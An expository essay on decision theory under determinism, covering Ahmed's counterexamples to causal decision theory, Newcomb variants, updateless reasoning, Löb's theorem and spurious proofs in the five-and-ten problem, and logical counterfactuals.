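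Ahmed compares the mistake to a bad bet on tennis. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95 percent of his future matches against Nadal, but Nadal will win all those on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal. He thinks following causal decision theory is like betting on Federer, because it means judging Suzie's acts by how they do across many worlds when she knows how each does in the actual one. A two-boxer may say that this begs the question, since the nearby worlds are supposed to show what an act would bring about. But it is hard to see why Suzie should care what her bet would have brought about in a world with different laws when she is certain to lose a dollar in this one.

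We can't avoid the problem by rejecting the first premise, because Ahmed has a version for laws that involve chance. In a simplified form, some past state Q was present in 20 percent of cases where people like Suzie raise their hands and 80 percent of cases where they lower them. Raising her hand pays $3 if Q was present and costs $1 if it wasn't. Lowering it pays $1 if Q was present and costs $3 if it wasn't. Those who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and those who lower them gain 20 cents, yet raising is better by $2 whether or not Q was present. But this version is less persuasive because some hand-raisers do win $3, and a two-boxer who is used to ignoring other players' average winnings can ignore them here too.

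### Betting on the laws

In the other case, you have to say whether some deterministic theory L is true, and you care only about being right.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| You endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| You deny L | 0 | 1 |

If you are 99 percent confident in L, you should obviously endorse it, but on Lewis's theory you should deny it. Suppose L is true and you are going to endorse it. If you had denied it instead, there would have been a small miracle, so L would have been false and you would still have been right. Now suppose L is true and you are going to deny it. If you had endorsed it instead, a miracle would again have made L false, so you would still have been wrong. You therefore do equally well by endorsing or denying L if it is true, and generally better by denying it if it is false.

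Suppose you think you are equally likely to endorse or deny L, whether or not it is true, and that a false L would have stayed false whatever you did. Then

EU(endorse) = 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

EU(deny) = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505.

Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that anyone who follows this advice signals something they confidently believe to be false. Ahmed's paper on the case, *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), argues that causal decision theory can avoid the counterexample only with a change that makes free will incompatible with determinism.

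If we change the past and keep the laws, L is true or false regardless of what you say about it. Endorsing it then has an expected utility of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Dorr's view therefore gives the right advice in both of Ahmed's cases.

But other bets are a problem for Dorr. Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases into a matching pair. In one, you are certain that no law is ever broken. Bet *a* pays $10 if that is right and nothing if it isn't, while bet *b* pays $1 if it is right and $11 if it isn't. You should take *a*, since you know it pays $10 and *b* pays $1. On Lewis's theory, though, if you are going to take *a*, you would have received $11 by taking *b*, because taking *b* would have required a miracle. If you are going to take *b*, you would have received nothing by taking *a*. Either way, *b* looks better by $1.

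The other bet has the same payoffs, but they depend on whether the universe began in a certain state, and you are certain that it did. The corresponding mistake now arises in a theory on which the past would have been different if you had acted differently. Such a theory implies that, if you are going to take *a*, the universe would have begun differently and you would have received $11 if you had taken *b*.

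| Choice | Advice if a small miracle changes the act | Advice if the past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie's bet on the past | Raise, and certainly lose $1 | Lower, and certainly win $1 |
| Endorse or deny L | Deny L, even if you are 99 percent confident in it | Endorse L |
| Gallow's bet on whether a law is broken | *b*, which pays $1 | *a*, which pays $10 |
| Gallow's bet on the initial state | *a*, which pays $10 | *b*, which pays $1 |

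Williamson and Sandgren describe a similar case. A scientist has overwhelming evidence that the universe was once in a certain state, and must endorse or deny that claim in print. Dorr's view permits the scientist to deny it. Dorr thinks such situations are too peculiar for our judgments about them to be reliable. Williamson and Sandgren reply that causal decision theorists can hardly say this, since Newcomb's problem is peculiar too.

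Gallow's own theory recommends *a* in both of his bets, because it keeps both the laws and the initial state. But it doesn't seem to help Suzie, because the truth of P depends on the distant past, which her choice doesn't influence. If Gallow holds P fixed, raising her hand looks better by $9, as before.

### One way of supposing cannot handle both

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's theory or Dorr's. Most decision theories evaluate an option by supposing that you take it, assigning probabilities to the ways the world might then be, and using those probabilities to average how good the outcomes are. They differ in how they do the supposing. Elga's result applies to any method that gives probabilities that add up to one and makes it certain that you take the option.

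The proof uses two problems. In both, you are more than 50 percent confident in a deterministic theory D, and you can raise your hand or keep it down. In one of them, raising your hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and you want only to be right. In the other, you care about a proposition H, which is that the state of the world at the beginning of 1900, together with D, guarantees that you now raise your hand. It is worth M to you that H is true and T to keep your hand down, where M and T are any positive amounts. If M is a million and T a thousand, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem:

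| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| You keep it down | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A causal decision theorist wants to say that you should endorse D in the first problem and keep your hand down in the second. Let the probabilities on each supposition be as follows.

| | D and H | H only | D only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
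| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together guarantee that you raise your hand, while D without H guarantees that you don't. When you bet on D, raising your hand wins with probability a, and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. So raising is better only if

a > d + f.

In the Newcomb problem, raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T, since you get T whatever else is true. Keeping it down has to be better even when T is tiny compared with M, and this requires

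d ≥ a + b.

Together, the two results give a > d + f ≥ a + b + f, so b + f is less than zero. But probabilities can't be negative, so no method of supposing gives both answers a causal decision theorist wants.

Elga also shows that if we try to hold both D and H fixed by giving each the same probability on both suppositions, we can't be more than 50 percent confident in D. Gallow can avoid this result because he doesn't let us combine what would have been true of the laws with what would have been true of the past, so his counterfactuals don't give ordinary probabilities over possible worlds.

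One response is that if the laws of nature are only a good summary of everything that happens, your choice may influence what they are, so you need not endorse D. Another is that you should raise your hand in the Newcomb problem. A third is to use small miracles for the Newcomb problem and a changed past for the bet on D, but this requires a rule for choosing between them, including in problems that combine features of both. Elga does not pick a solution. Given Suzie's bet, the advice to keep your hand down is the easiest to give up, because the same reasoning leads Suzie to a certain loss.

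Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, looks for the mistake in an assumption about the agent's probabilities. She treats the true laws as a perfect predictor. You may be confident that you know the laws and still have no idea what they predict you will do, because you don't know the exact past state of the world. As you deliberate and become more inclined to raise your hand, you should become more confident that the laws predicted you would raise it.

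Elga's proof assumes that in both problems you start from the same probabilities and then suppose each act in the same way. Fusco uses a version of causal decision theory on which your probabilities change while you deliberate, since how good an option looks can depend on how likely you think you are to take it. She argues that causal decision theorists can therefore reject Elga's assumption. If she is right, the two pieces of advice don't contradict each other. But what you learn from your inclinations then affects the advice you get, and a one-boxer will ask why this evidence should count in some problems and not in others.

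### Ignoring outcomes that the laws rule out

A more direct solution is to keep causal decision theory and tell agents not to count on outcomes they know to be impossible. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, illustrate this with a woman named Simone, who can bet on a claim about the past that she is 99 percent sure is true. If it is, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it isn't, she loses $10. But she also knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws determine that she will refuse the bet. On the point reading, accepting is worth

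0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90.

Yet Simone can't win the car unless a law fails. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win it if the claim were true and she took the bet, but they consider this counterfactual irrelevant to her decision. On their theory, she first rules out any outcome she knows would break a law and then calculates expected utility from the remaining outcomes. Accepting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so she should refuse. By the same method, Suzie should lower her hand.

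Under a rule that excludes outcomes that would break a law, you should still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with a good record could make a mistake without breaking any law, so the rule doesn't exclude the outcome in which you take both boxes and find the million. The rule doesn't specify how sure you must be that an outcome would break a law before you exclude it. If it requires certainty, someone who is only 99 percent sure must give the outcome full weight. If 99 percent is enough, two people who are 99 percent and 98.99 percent sure get very different advice.

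Other causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, answer that Suzie doesn't face a real decision, since each possible state of the world allows only one act. Sandgren and Williamson reply with Barbara and Ian, who each believe that the past has determined which of two bets they will take. Barbara is almost certain that the past has determined that she will take a bet that would cost her $100, and Ian is almost certain that it has determined that he will take the same bet and win $200. Surely we should advise Ian to take the bet and Barbara not to, but we would have no advice to give either of them if they had no decision to make.

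Crossing out outcomes doesn't solve the bet on L, so Williamson and Sandgren add a further change in their later paper, one version of which uses impossible worlds. Following Daniel Nolan, they say the nearest world in which you choose differently may have exactly the same past and laws as ours, even though together these rule out that choice. They keep this impossibility as small as they can, because a world containing every contradiction would be useless for working out what follows. L is then true or false whatever you say about it, so you should endorse it if you are confident in it.

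Their alternative is to interpret your statement as a claim about the actual world, so a small miracle in some other world doesn't make it false that L holds in this one. Someone could still insist that you are betting on the laws of whichever world you would have been in. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this isn't a coherent decision, because the way your winnings depend on your act would itself depend on your act. That answer seems weak compared with their own reply to Joyce, but the case for using impossible worlds doesn't depend on it.

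They also provide a counterexample to the third premise. The right advice about L comes from a world with the same past and laws as ours, in which you do what that past and those laws rule out. That world is even less possible than one with a small miracle, which at least is consistent with its own laws.

### Kment's revised theory

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment tries to solve both of Ahmed's cases with one principle. On this principle, when you deliberate, you should accept all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and, if nothing causes earlier events, the whole past. You don't know all these facts, so you should evaluate each option on the assumption that they allow you to take it.

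This gives the right advice to Suzie. If the past and the laws allow her to raise her hand, then P is false and she loses $1. If they allow her to lower it, P is true and she wins $1. Kment also has an example in which crossing out impossible outcomes is not enough. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60 percent chance of landing tails. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if either P is true or the coin landed heads, and she wins $1 by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. Otherwise she gets nothing. Whichever act she chooses, she could win or lose without breaking any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule crosses out nothing. If p is the probability of P, it gives

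EU(raise) = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4

EU(lower) = 0.6p.

The rule therefore tells her to raise her hand. But if she does, P is false, and she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40 percent chance. If she lowers it, P is true, and she has a 60 percent chance of winning. Kment's theory gives this advice because it rules out the combination of raising her hand and P, not just particular payoffs.

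It can also tell you to deny a theory that you think is probably true. Suppose exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message:

- There is a 60 percent chance that L is true and that the past determines that you will deny it.
- There is a 10 percent chance that L is true and that the past determines that you will endorse it.
- There is a 30 percent chance that L is false and that nothing determines what you will say.

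You are 70 percent confident in L. But you can endorse L only on the last two blackboards, and it is true on just one of them, so you would be right with a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or one quarter. You can deny L on the first and last blackboards, and you would be right with a probability of 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or one third. Kment finds this result plausible on reflection. It seems to follow from the third premise, since most of your confidence in L comes from a case in which you couldn't endorse it.

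In Newcomb's problem, Kment's advice depends on determinism. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and that you think there is an even chance that the million is in B2. If you are certain that nothing outside your influence determines your choice, the expected payoffs are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If you are certain that something does, they are $990,000 and $11,000. Someone who is unsure should take a weighted average. If the weight of determinism is w for both options, one-boxing is better when

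979,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

which is true whenever w is more than 1/980. Almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should then take one box.

Critics object that the theory's advice changes too suddenly. Under the theory, you should take both boxes if you are certain that the past gives one of your options a 99.99 percent chance, but only one box if you are certain that the past guarantees that option. Kment replies that when only one option is possible, learning which one tells you a great deal about what is in B2, so the payoffs should change a lot. This explains the jump, but it is still strange for advice about money to depend so heavily on a difference in chance that nobody could detect.

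### Comparing only possible worlds

One reader of Leong's posts argues that point counterfactuals are mistakes, because they describe no possible world, and that decisions don't need counterfactuals at all. On this view, we should list the worlds that fit what we know, work out how likely and how good each is, and see which acts go with the best results. The reader adds that when people speak of a different past, they can only mean a different microscopic state that fits everything they have observed.

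On this view, Suzie compares worlds in which she raises her hand and loses a dollar with worlds in which she lowers it and wins one. Someone confident in L finds that people who endorse it are usually right. In Newcomb's problem, most worlds in which you take only B2 contain the million. Cr(O/X), the confidence in an outcome given an act, gives the same answers.

The view therefore has the same problem as that rule in the case of the gene that makes people chew gum. If the link between the gene and chewing is strong enough, worlds in which you chew will on average be worse than worlds in which you don't, although chewing itself lowers your risk. All these worlds are possible, so we can't choose which to compare by asking which are possible. We would have to compare worlds in which you have the same genes, and that means already deciding what to hold fixed.

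Leong agrees that no possible world matches a point counterfactual but still thinks decisions involve counterfactuals, since we choose by comparing imagined histories. Leong also applies the demand for consistency to functional decision theory, because the theory requires supposing that a function has an output it does not have.

### False but useful

A point counterfactual can be useful even if what it describes is impossible, just as a city map is useful although it treats the ground as flat. Leong defends point counterfactuals as useful approximations to consistent ones. The approximation is good enough for the careless man and his umbrella, but it fails when a consistent history would also have to change something in the environment that affects the outcome, such as a prediction.

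Two-boxers have a stronger defence. The point counterfactual may be the right tool for finding out what a choice contributes by itself, which requires separating the choice from its causes. They then don't have to regard it as an approximation to anything. Fernandes (2024) gives this idea some support in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*. She argues that we should justify a method of evaluating counterfactuals by what we use it for, and shouldn't expect one relation to serve both for controlling things and for reasoning about evidence.

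Her own proposal is meant for reasoning about evidence. Suppose your friend Clare meets you at a café. If she hadn't, you would probably have received a message explaining why. To reach this answer, we go back to the latest time at which her coming and her not coming were both reasonably likely, and work out what would probably have followed if she hadn't come. This imagined history changes the past a little but needs no miracle, so it is a better guide to the message than a history in which Clare inexplicably swerves past the door. But this doesn't mean we should use the same history to decide what Clare could achieve by staying away.

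The dispute therefore depends on the third premise. Suzie's bet supports a limited version of it, since she shouldn't raise her hand hoping for a win that she knows the laws rule out. The full premise is harder to defend, because an impossible history is a good guide to choices involving L, while Dorr's possible histories are a bad guide to choices involving the initial state of the universe. The limited version doesn't settle Newcomb's problem when the predictor could make a mistake. It applies most clearly when the predictor can't be wrong. In that case, a two-boxer who would lower their hand in Suzie's place has to explain why the two cases are different.

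## Problems in which only one choice is consistent

Requiring histories to be consistent can guide a choice only if at least two consistent histories remain to compare. In Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, there may be only one. You walk in and see $1,000 in B1 and $1 million in B2. A perfect predictor put the million there if and only if it predicted that you would take only B2 on seeing it full. The million is there and the predictor is never wrong, so you will take only B2. There is no consistent history in which you see the million and take both boxes.

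On the point reading, we can still compare the two choices, because the million stays in the box if you take both, and you leave with $1,001,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes to anyone who sees a full box, although a perfect predictor will never show a full box to someone who follows this advice. On the timeless reading, a person who takes both boxes finds B2 empty. That history is consistent, but the person in it never sees the million. If we hold fixed what you saw, only the actual history remains, and Leong accepts that "What should the agent do?" then has a trivial answer, because the problem allows only one choice.

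It helps to write down what a person would do in each case, whichever of the two they actually meet.

| If B2 is full | If B2 is empty | The predictor | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes only B2 | takes only B2 | fills B2 | $1,000,000 |
| takes only B2 | takes both | fills B2 | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes only B2 | leaves B2 empty | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | leaves B2 empty | $1,000 |

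The predictor looks only at the first column, so someone who finds B2 empty can take one box or two without proving the predictor wrong. Only someone who sees the million has an option that would prove it wrong.

The third row contains a contrary person who always does the opposite of what the box suggests. Such people are a problem for any predictor that reveals its predictions. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that, even under determinism, a simple machine can take a prediction of its own output and then produce the other output. No predictor can correctly tell such a machine what it will do. In the transparent problem, the predictor can avoid being wrong by leaving B2 empty. The contrary person then takes only the empty box, but the predictor was still right about what they would have done if it had been full.

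### Forgetting what you saw

In 2019, Leong proposed to repair such problems by "erasure", dropping some of what the agent knows until more than one consistent history remains. In the transparent problem, we want to drop the fact that you will take only B2. But seeing the million implies this fact, so we also have to drop the fact that you see it. The remaining rules allow you either to see the million, take only B2 and get $1,000,000, or to see an empty box, take both boxes and get $1,000, so taking only B2 is better.

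This changes whom the question is about. We began with a person who sees the million, and we now compare everyone who might reach the end of the game, whatever they saw. Leong makes this change openly, but a two-boxer can fairly say that it replaces the question. The person in the room wanted to know what to do after seeing the million, and the answer depends on comparing them with someone who never saw it.

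Sometimes we also have to decide how much to forget. Suppose that if you take only B2, you will then be offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and if you take both boxes, a choice between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how you decide, we can't say what taking only B2 is worth, because some people who do it will then pick the smaller sum. If we remember that you always choose what pays most, we can work out the later choices, but the same fact also determines the first one. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies, each covering all three decisions.

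| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Only B2, then $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Only B2, then $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes, then nothing | $1,000 |
| Both boxes, then $10 million | $10,001,000 |

Each policy has a single total, so we no longer need to know what kind of chooser you are. The best policy is to take both boxes, and anyone who follows it finds B2 empty.

Leong later came to think that the talk of erasure was misleading. In the transparent problem, the repair had weakened the assumption that you see a full box, rather than removing it. The new assumption was "either you see a full box or the predictor simulates you seeing one". Since the predictor was examining you all along, weakening the assumption is nearly equivalent to removing it, but it is much easier to argue that the weakened version is still the same problem. On this view, we should ask which assumption to relax, and what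 counts as the same problem is largely a matter of convention.

Leong's follow-up, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, adds a further reason. The wording of a problem often suggests which facts hold in every history and which hold only in the actual one. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every history, whereas "the first box contains $1,000" might not. "B2 contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" gives a general rule and then a particular fact. We don't need to erase anything if the wording makes this distinction clear, and if it doesn't, the problem is ambiguous and erasing a fact only hides the ambiguity. This seems right for written puzzles, but it is less helpful to someone who is actually in the room and has seen the money, because they have no wording to consult.

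### Asking about an input

Erasure also leaves it unclear what the predictor predicts for a two-boxer. The predictor fills B2 according to what you would do if you saw the million, and that situation is impossible for a two-boxer.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, also by Leong, answers this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if you are going to pay $50 when you get there. Being left in the desert is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. If the driver predicts perfectly, a person who never pays will never reach town. The question "what would this person do in town?" therefore has a contradictory antecedent, from which anything follows.

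We could make the driver slightly fallible. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everybody when it is 1, and is otherwise perfect. A person who never pays then reaches town once in 10,000 times, and we can easily imagine them there even if the number drawn was 120. On average, never paying costs 0.9999 × 1,000,000 = $999,900, and paying costs $50. But this is a different driver, and an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from one that makes even very rare mistakes.

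Leong's repair keeps the driver perfect and works as follows:

1. Find a kind of agent that can reach town without contradiction, such as one that always pays.
2. Write down everything that agent would observe on the way, including the rules of the problem.
3. Give this record to the decision procedure of the agent that never pays.
4. Treat whatever it puts out as what that agent would have done in town.

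The procedure outputs "don't pay", so the driver leaves that agent in the desert. We can ask how an agent responds to an input that describes an impossible situation, even if it may be meaningless to ask what the agent would do in that situation. The agent can have a settled response even if it recognises that the record can't be true of it, because its own picture of the world could be mistaken. In the transparent problem, the input is the sight of a full box, and the first column of the table lists the responses.

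The question has changed again, from what you would do in town to what your decision procedure would output for a certain record. Leong later realised that updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, already did something very similar. An agent that follows this theory chooses a policy before considering what it has observed, then does what the policy prescribes for that observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that such an agent does at least as well as one that starts from its observations, since it can choose the policy of acting exactly as the other would.

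*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Under the better policy, she hides a low card and loses 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it.

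Someone who has already drawn the low card, and will play only once, may wonder why losses in a history that didn't happen should matter now. This is essentially Schwarz's complaint about refusing blackmail after the threat has arrived. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more practical difficulty that choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet, and a real agent often has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

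### Five dollars or ten

We can run out of alternatives without any predictor, if an agent knows enough about itself. The standard illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants only money. Let A be what it takes and U what it gets, so that U = A. An agent that is certain to take the $5 gives "A = 10" a probability of zero, and its confidence in getting $10, given that it takes the $10, is then

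Cr(U = 10 / A = 10) = Cr(U = 10 and A = 10) / Cr(A = 10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. An agent that reasons by proofs has a worse problem, because it gets a definite answer that is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own program and the program that pays it. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks harmless, since we expect it to find only that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

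The arrow is the simple "if" of formal logic, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and write □P for "P is provable". The agent's own theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe programs), can reason like this:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent will find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
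3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. And "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half true whatever U is.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

This shows only that a proof of P would make P true. But Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it also proves P (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, which makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent avoids the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it avoids the $10.

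### Why Löb's theorem holds

The theorem rests on a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Three facts about provability do the rest, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists them as the source of the trouble:

- Whatever the theory proves, it also proves to be provable.
- If X → Y is provable and X is provable, then Y is provable.
- If X is provable, it is provable that X is provable.

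The proof then runs:

1. By its construction, S is equivalent to □S → P.
2. So if S is provable, □S → P is provable too.
3. If S is provable, then □S is also provable, by the third fact.
4. From 2 and 3, if S is provable, P is provable. That is, □S → □P.
5. We are given □P → P, so □S → P.
6. But that is what S amounts to, so we have proved S.
7. Since we have proved S, □S holds, and from 5 we get P.

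*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences like S, and offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. But a new logic of belief doesn't help the agent with the two bills as long as the agent acts on proofs in ordinary arithmetic, where all three facts hold.

A real program can't search forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for limited searches. Roughly, if the theory can prove, for every large limit k, that a certain statement is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols, then the statement has such a proof once k is large enough. Nobody has a good general estimate of how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by computing the smallest limit that works for a weak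 theory and a pair of simple programs.

A proof that makes itself true can also have a good result. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by reading its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof therefore exists. The logic is the same as in the choice between $5 and $10. The FairBots benefit from it because their programmers wanted them to cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, whereas the agent choosing between the bills treats its proof as information about what each bill is worth.

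### Small repairs that fail

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example slightly favors the $5, since the program takes the $5 when it finds the proof and the $10 by default. We could instead have the agent search for short proofs first and act on the first one it finds that shows one bill is better. It then takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But suppose we replace the paying program with a complicated one that does the same thing. The honest proof now has to cover all the complications, while the spurious proof can skip them and stay short.

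Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This often doesn't block the spurious proof, since an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the two bills can still go wrong within that 95 percent. Uncertainty can also produce strange expectations. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that if it went right, it would be insane and things would go badly. If that is why it always goes left, it has made a mistake, even though its probabilities are all well defined. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, on supposing that it takes the best action, would pay a large sum to be reset. We faced a similar choice earlier with the last-minute whim, between imagining a different person and imagining a malfunction.

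We could also force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what happens. This works if it plays many similar games. But a rare, unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unforeseeable theft might pay very well, because the interviewer would not have detected any tendency to steal, but someone who steals as a matter of policy would never get the job. In this example, the agent would learn something close to point counterfactuals from forced exploration, even though the habit is what matters.

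### Defying proofs about oneself

A more radical remedy is for the agent to do something else whenever it finds a proof that it will take a particular action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) recommends this because an agent that acts as such proofs predict is easy to manipulate. If proving that the agent will take an action would make it take that action, then by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the action is.

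The agent with the two bills would first look for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it found one, it would take the $10 at once. This blocks the spurious proof at step 2. The theory can no longer infer from "P is provable" that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might first find a proof that it won't take the $10. To rule that out, the theory would have to prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that something is unprovable would amount to the theory proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent theory of this kind can do. This argument assumes that the agent's search has no limit.

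The method is effective, but it only stops the agent from knowing what it will do. It doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An onlooker with a stronger theory may be able to prove that the agent takes the $10, and can still ask what it would have got by taking the $5. Leong regards the method as a trick that lets us act as though we had forgotten something without forgetting it. The method is also risky, because an agent with this rule must do something terrible if it ever finds a proof that it won't. One undetected mistake in its proof checker could therefore be disastrous.

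### Ranking consequences by length of proof

Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that when "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 0" are both provable because the antecedent is false, the one with the much shorter proof is the real counterfactual. The complicated paying program already makes this doubtful, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes it with an agent that has two actions, 1 and 2. PA stands for Peano arithmetic.

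- Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.
- The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10". Otherwise it takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so we expect the agent would have received 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves "A = 1 → U = 0". To see this, reason inside PA and suppose that A = 1 and U is not 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise U would be 0. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10". PA also proves that the search succeeded, so it proves A = 1, then U = 10, and then its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

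A short proof supports the wrong answer, and PA has no proof of the right one because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially and action 1 would yield 0. In fact the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

The post traces the error to the step from "the agent took action 1" to "its search must have succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it backtracks from the action to its cause. Pearl's method would cut the action off from the search that produced it, and the post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of this cut. Someone who prefers timeless counterfactuals can answer that we should have changed the agent and left arithmetic alone. A different program that simply takes action 1 gets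 10. That is the right answer, but we got it by deciding which part of the history to change, without using proof length.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, with distance based on the lengths of proofs. A counterexample refuted this version too.

### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren used impossible worlds for bets on the laws of nature, and philosophers also use them for suppositions that logic rules out. By Lewis's rule, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" are both true, because no possible world contains a squared circle. Most people would accept only the first. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* describes the usual remedy, which is to add impossible worlds and represent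 each by the set of sentences true there. The nearest world where Hobbes succeeds can then be one where people are surprised and the children are still sick.

For an agent that is going to take the $5, we would look for the nearest world in which its program outputs 10, and we want the agent to get $10 there. But the theory doesn't say how to find the nearest impossible world, which was the whole difficulty. Huang and Wen's *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) separates worlds that break only metaphysical truths, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, from worlds that break logic. Ordinary reasoning still works in the first kind, but in the second any sentence may be true or false regardless of the others, so nothing guarantees that taking the $10 yields $10.

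The program's actual output follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so at least one axiom has to fail in any world where the agent's output is different. Such a world might still obey logic if we treat arithmetic as separate from logic, but we would need to know which axiom fails and what else would fail with it.

Kocurek and Jerzak have a different objection. They think that someone who says "if this sentence were both true and not true, not everything would be true" has given "not" a new meaning, because with its ordinary meaning, everything follows from a contradiction. They therefore take such claims to be about what would be true under other conventions for using words. This may suit disputes about logic, but the agent wants to know what it would get if it took the $10, in the ordinary sense of "took".

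### What the agent doesn't yet know

A more modest proposal allows any supposition that is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. Someone who hasn't factorised 3871 can suppose that it is prime, and infer that it has no factor between 1 and itself. They can't yet derive a contradiction from this supposition, so it doesn't disrupt the rest of their reasoning. When they discover that 3871 is 49 × 79, they drop the supposition and whatever they inferred from it. In the same way, an agent that is still deliberating can suppose that it takes either bill.

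This fits the ordinary experience of deciding, but it allows the agent to suppose different actions only until it learns what it will do. After that, we can't ask what would have happened if it had chosen differently, though people ask this when they assign blame or learn from a mistake. The proposal also specifies which suppositions are allowed but not what follows from them, so an agent can comply with it and still find a spurious proof before settling on an action.

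We could give the agent probabilities for what it hasn't yet proved, such as what a program will do. Levine describes logical induction, which does this by pricing mathematical sentences like shares, so that no reasonably fast trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits as more theorems are proved. But sensible probabilities are not enough, since the agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray strikes had them too.

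### Leaving a hole for the agent

Leong returns to forgetting to solve the choice between $5 and $10. If the agent remembers that it always maximises its winnings, only one choice is consistent. So it should forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which are greatest when p is 0. No spurious proof arises, because the agent no longer uses the premise about its own program that the proof needs. Leong suggests using the method where the reward depends only on the agent's actual or predicted output. If it also depends on something else, such as how long the program runs, forgetting the program may remove something that matters.

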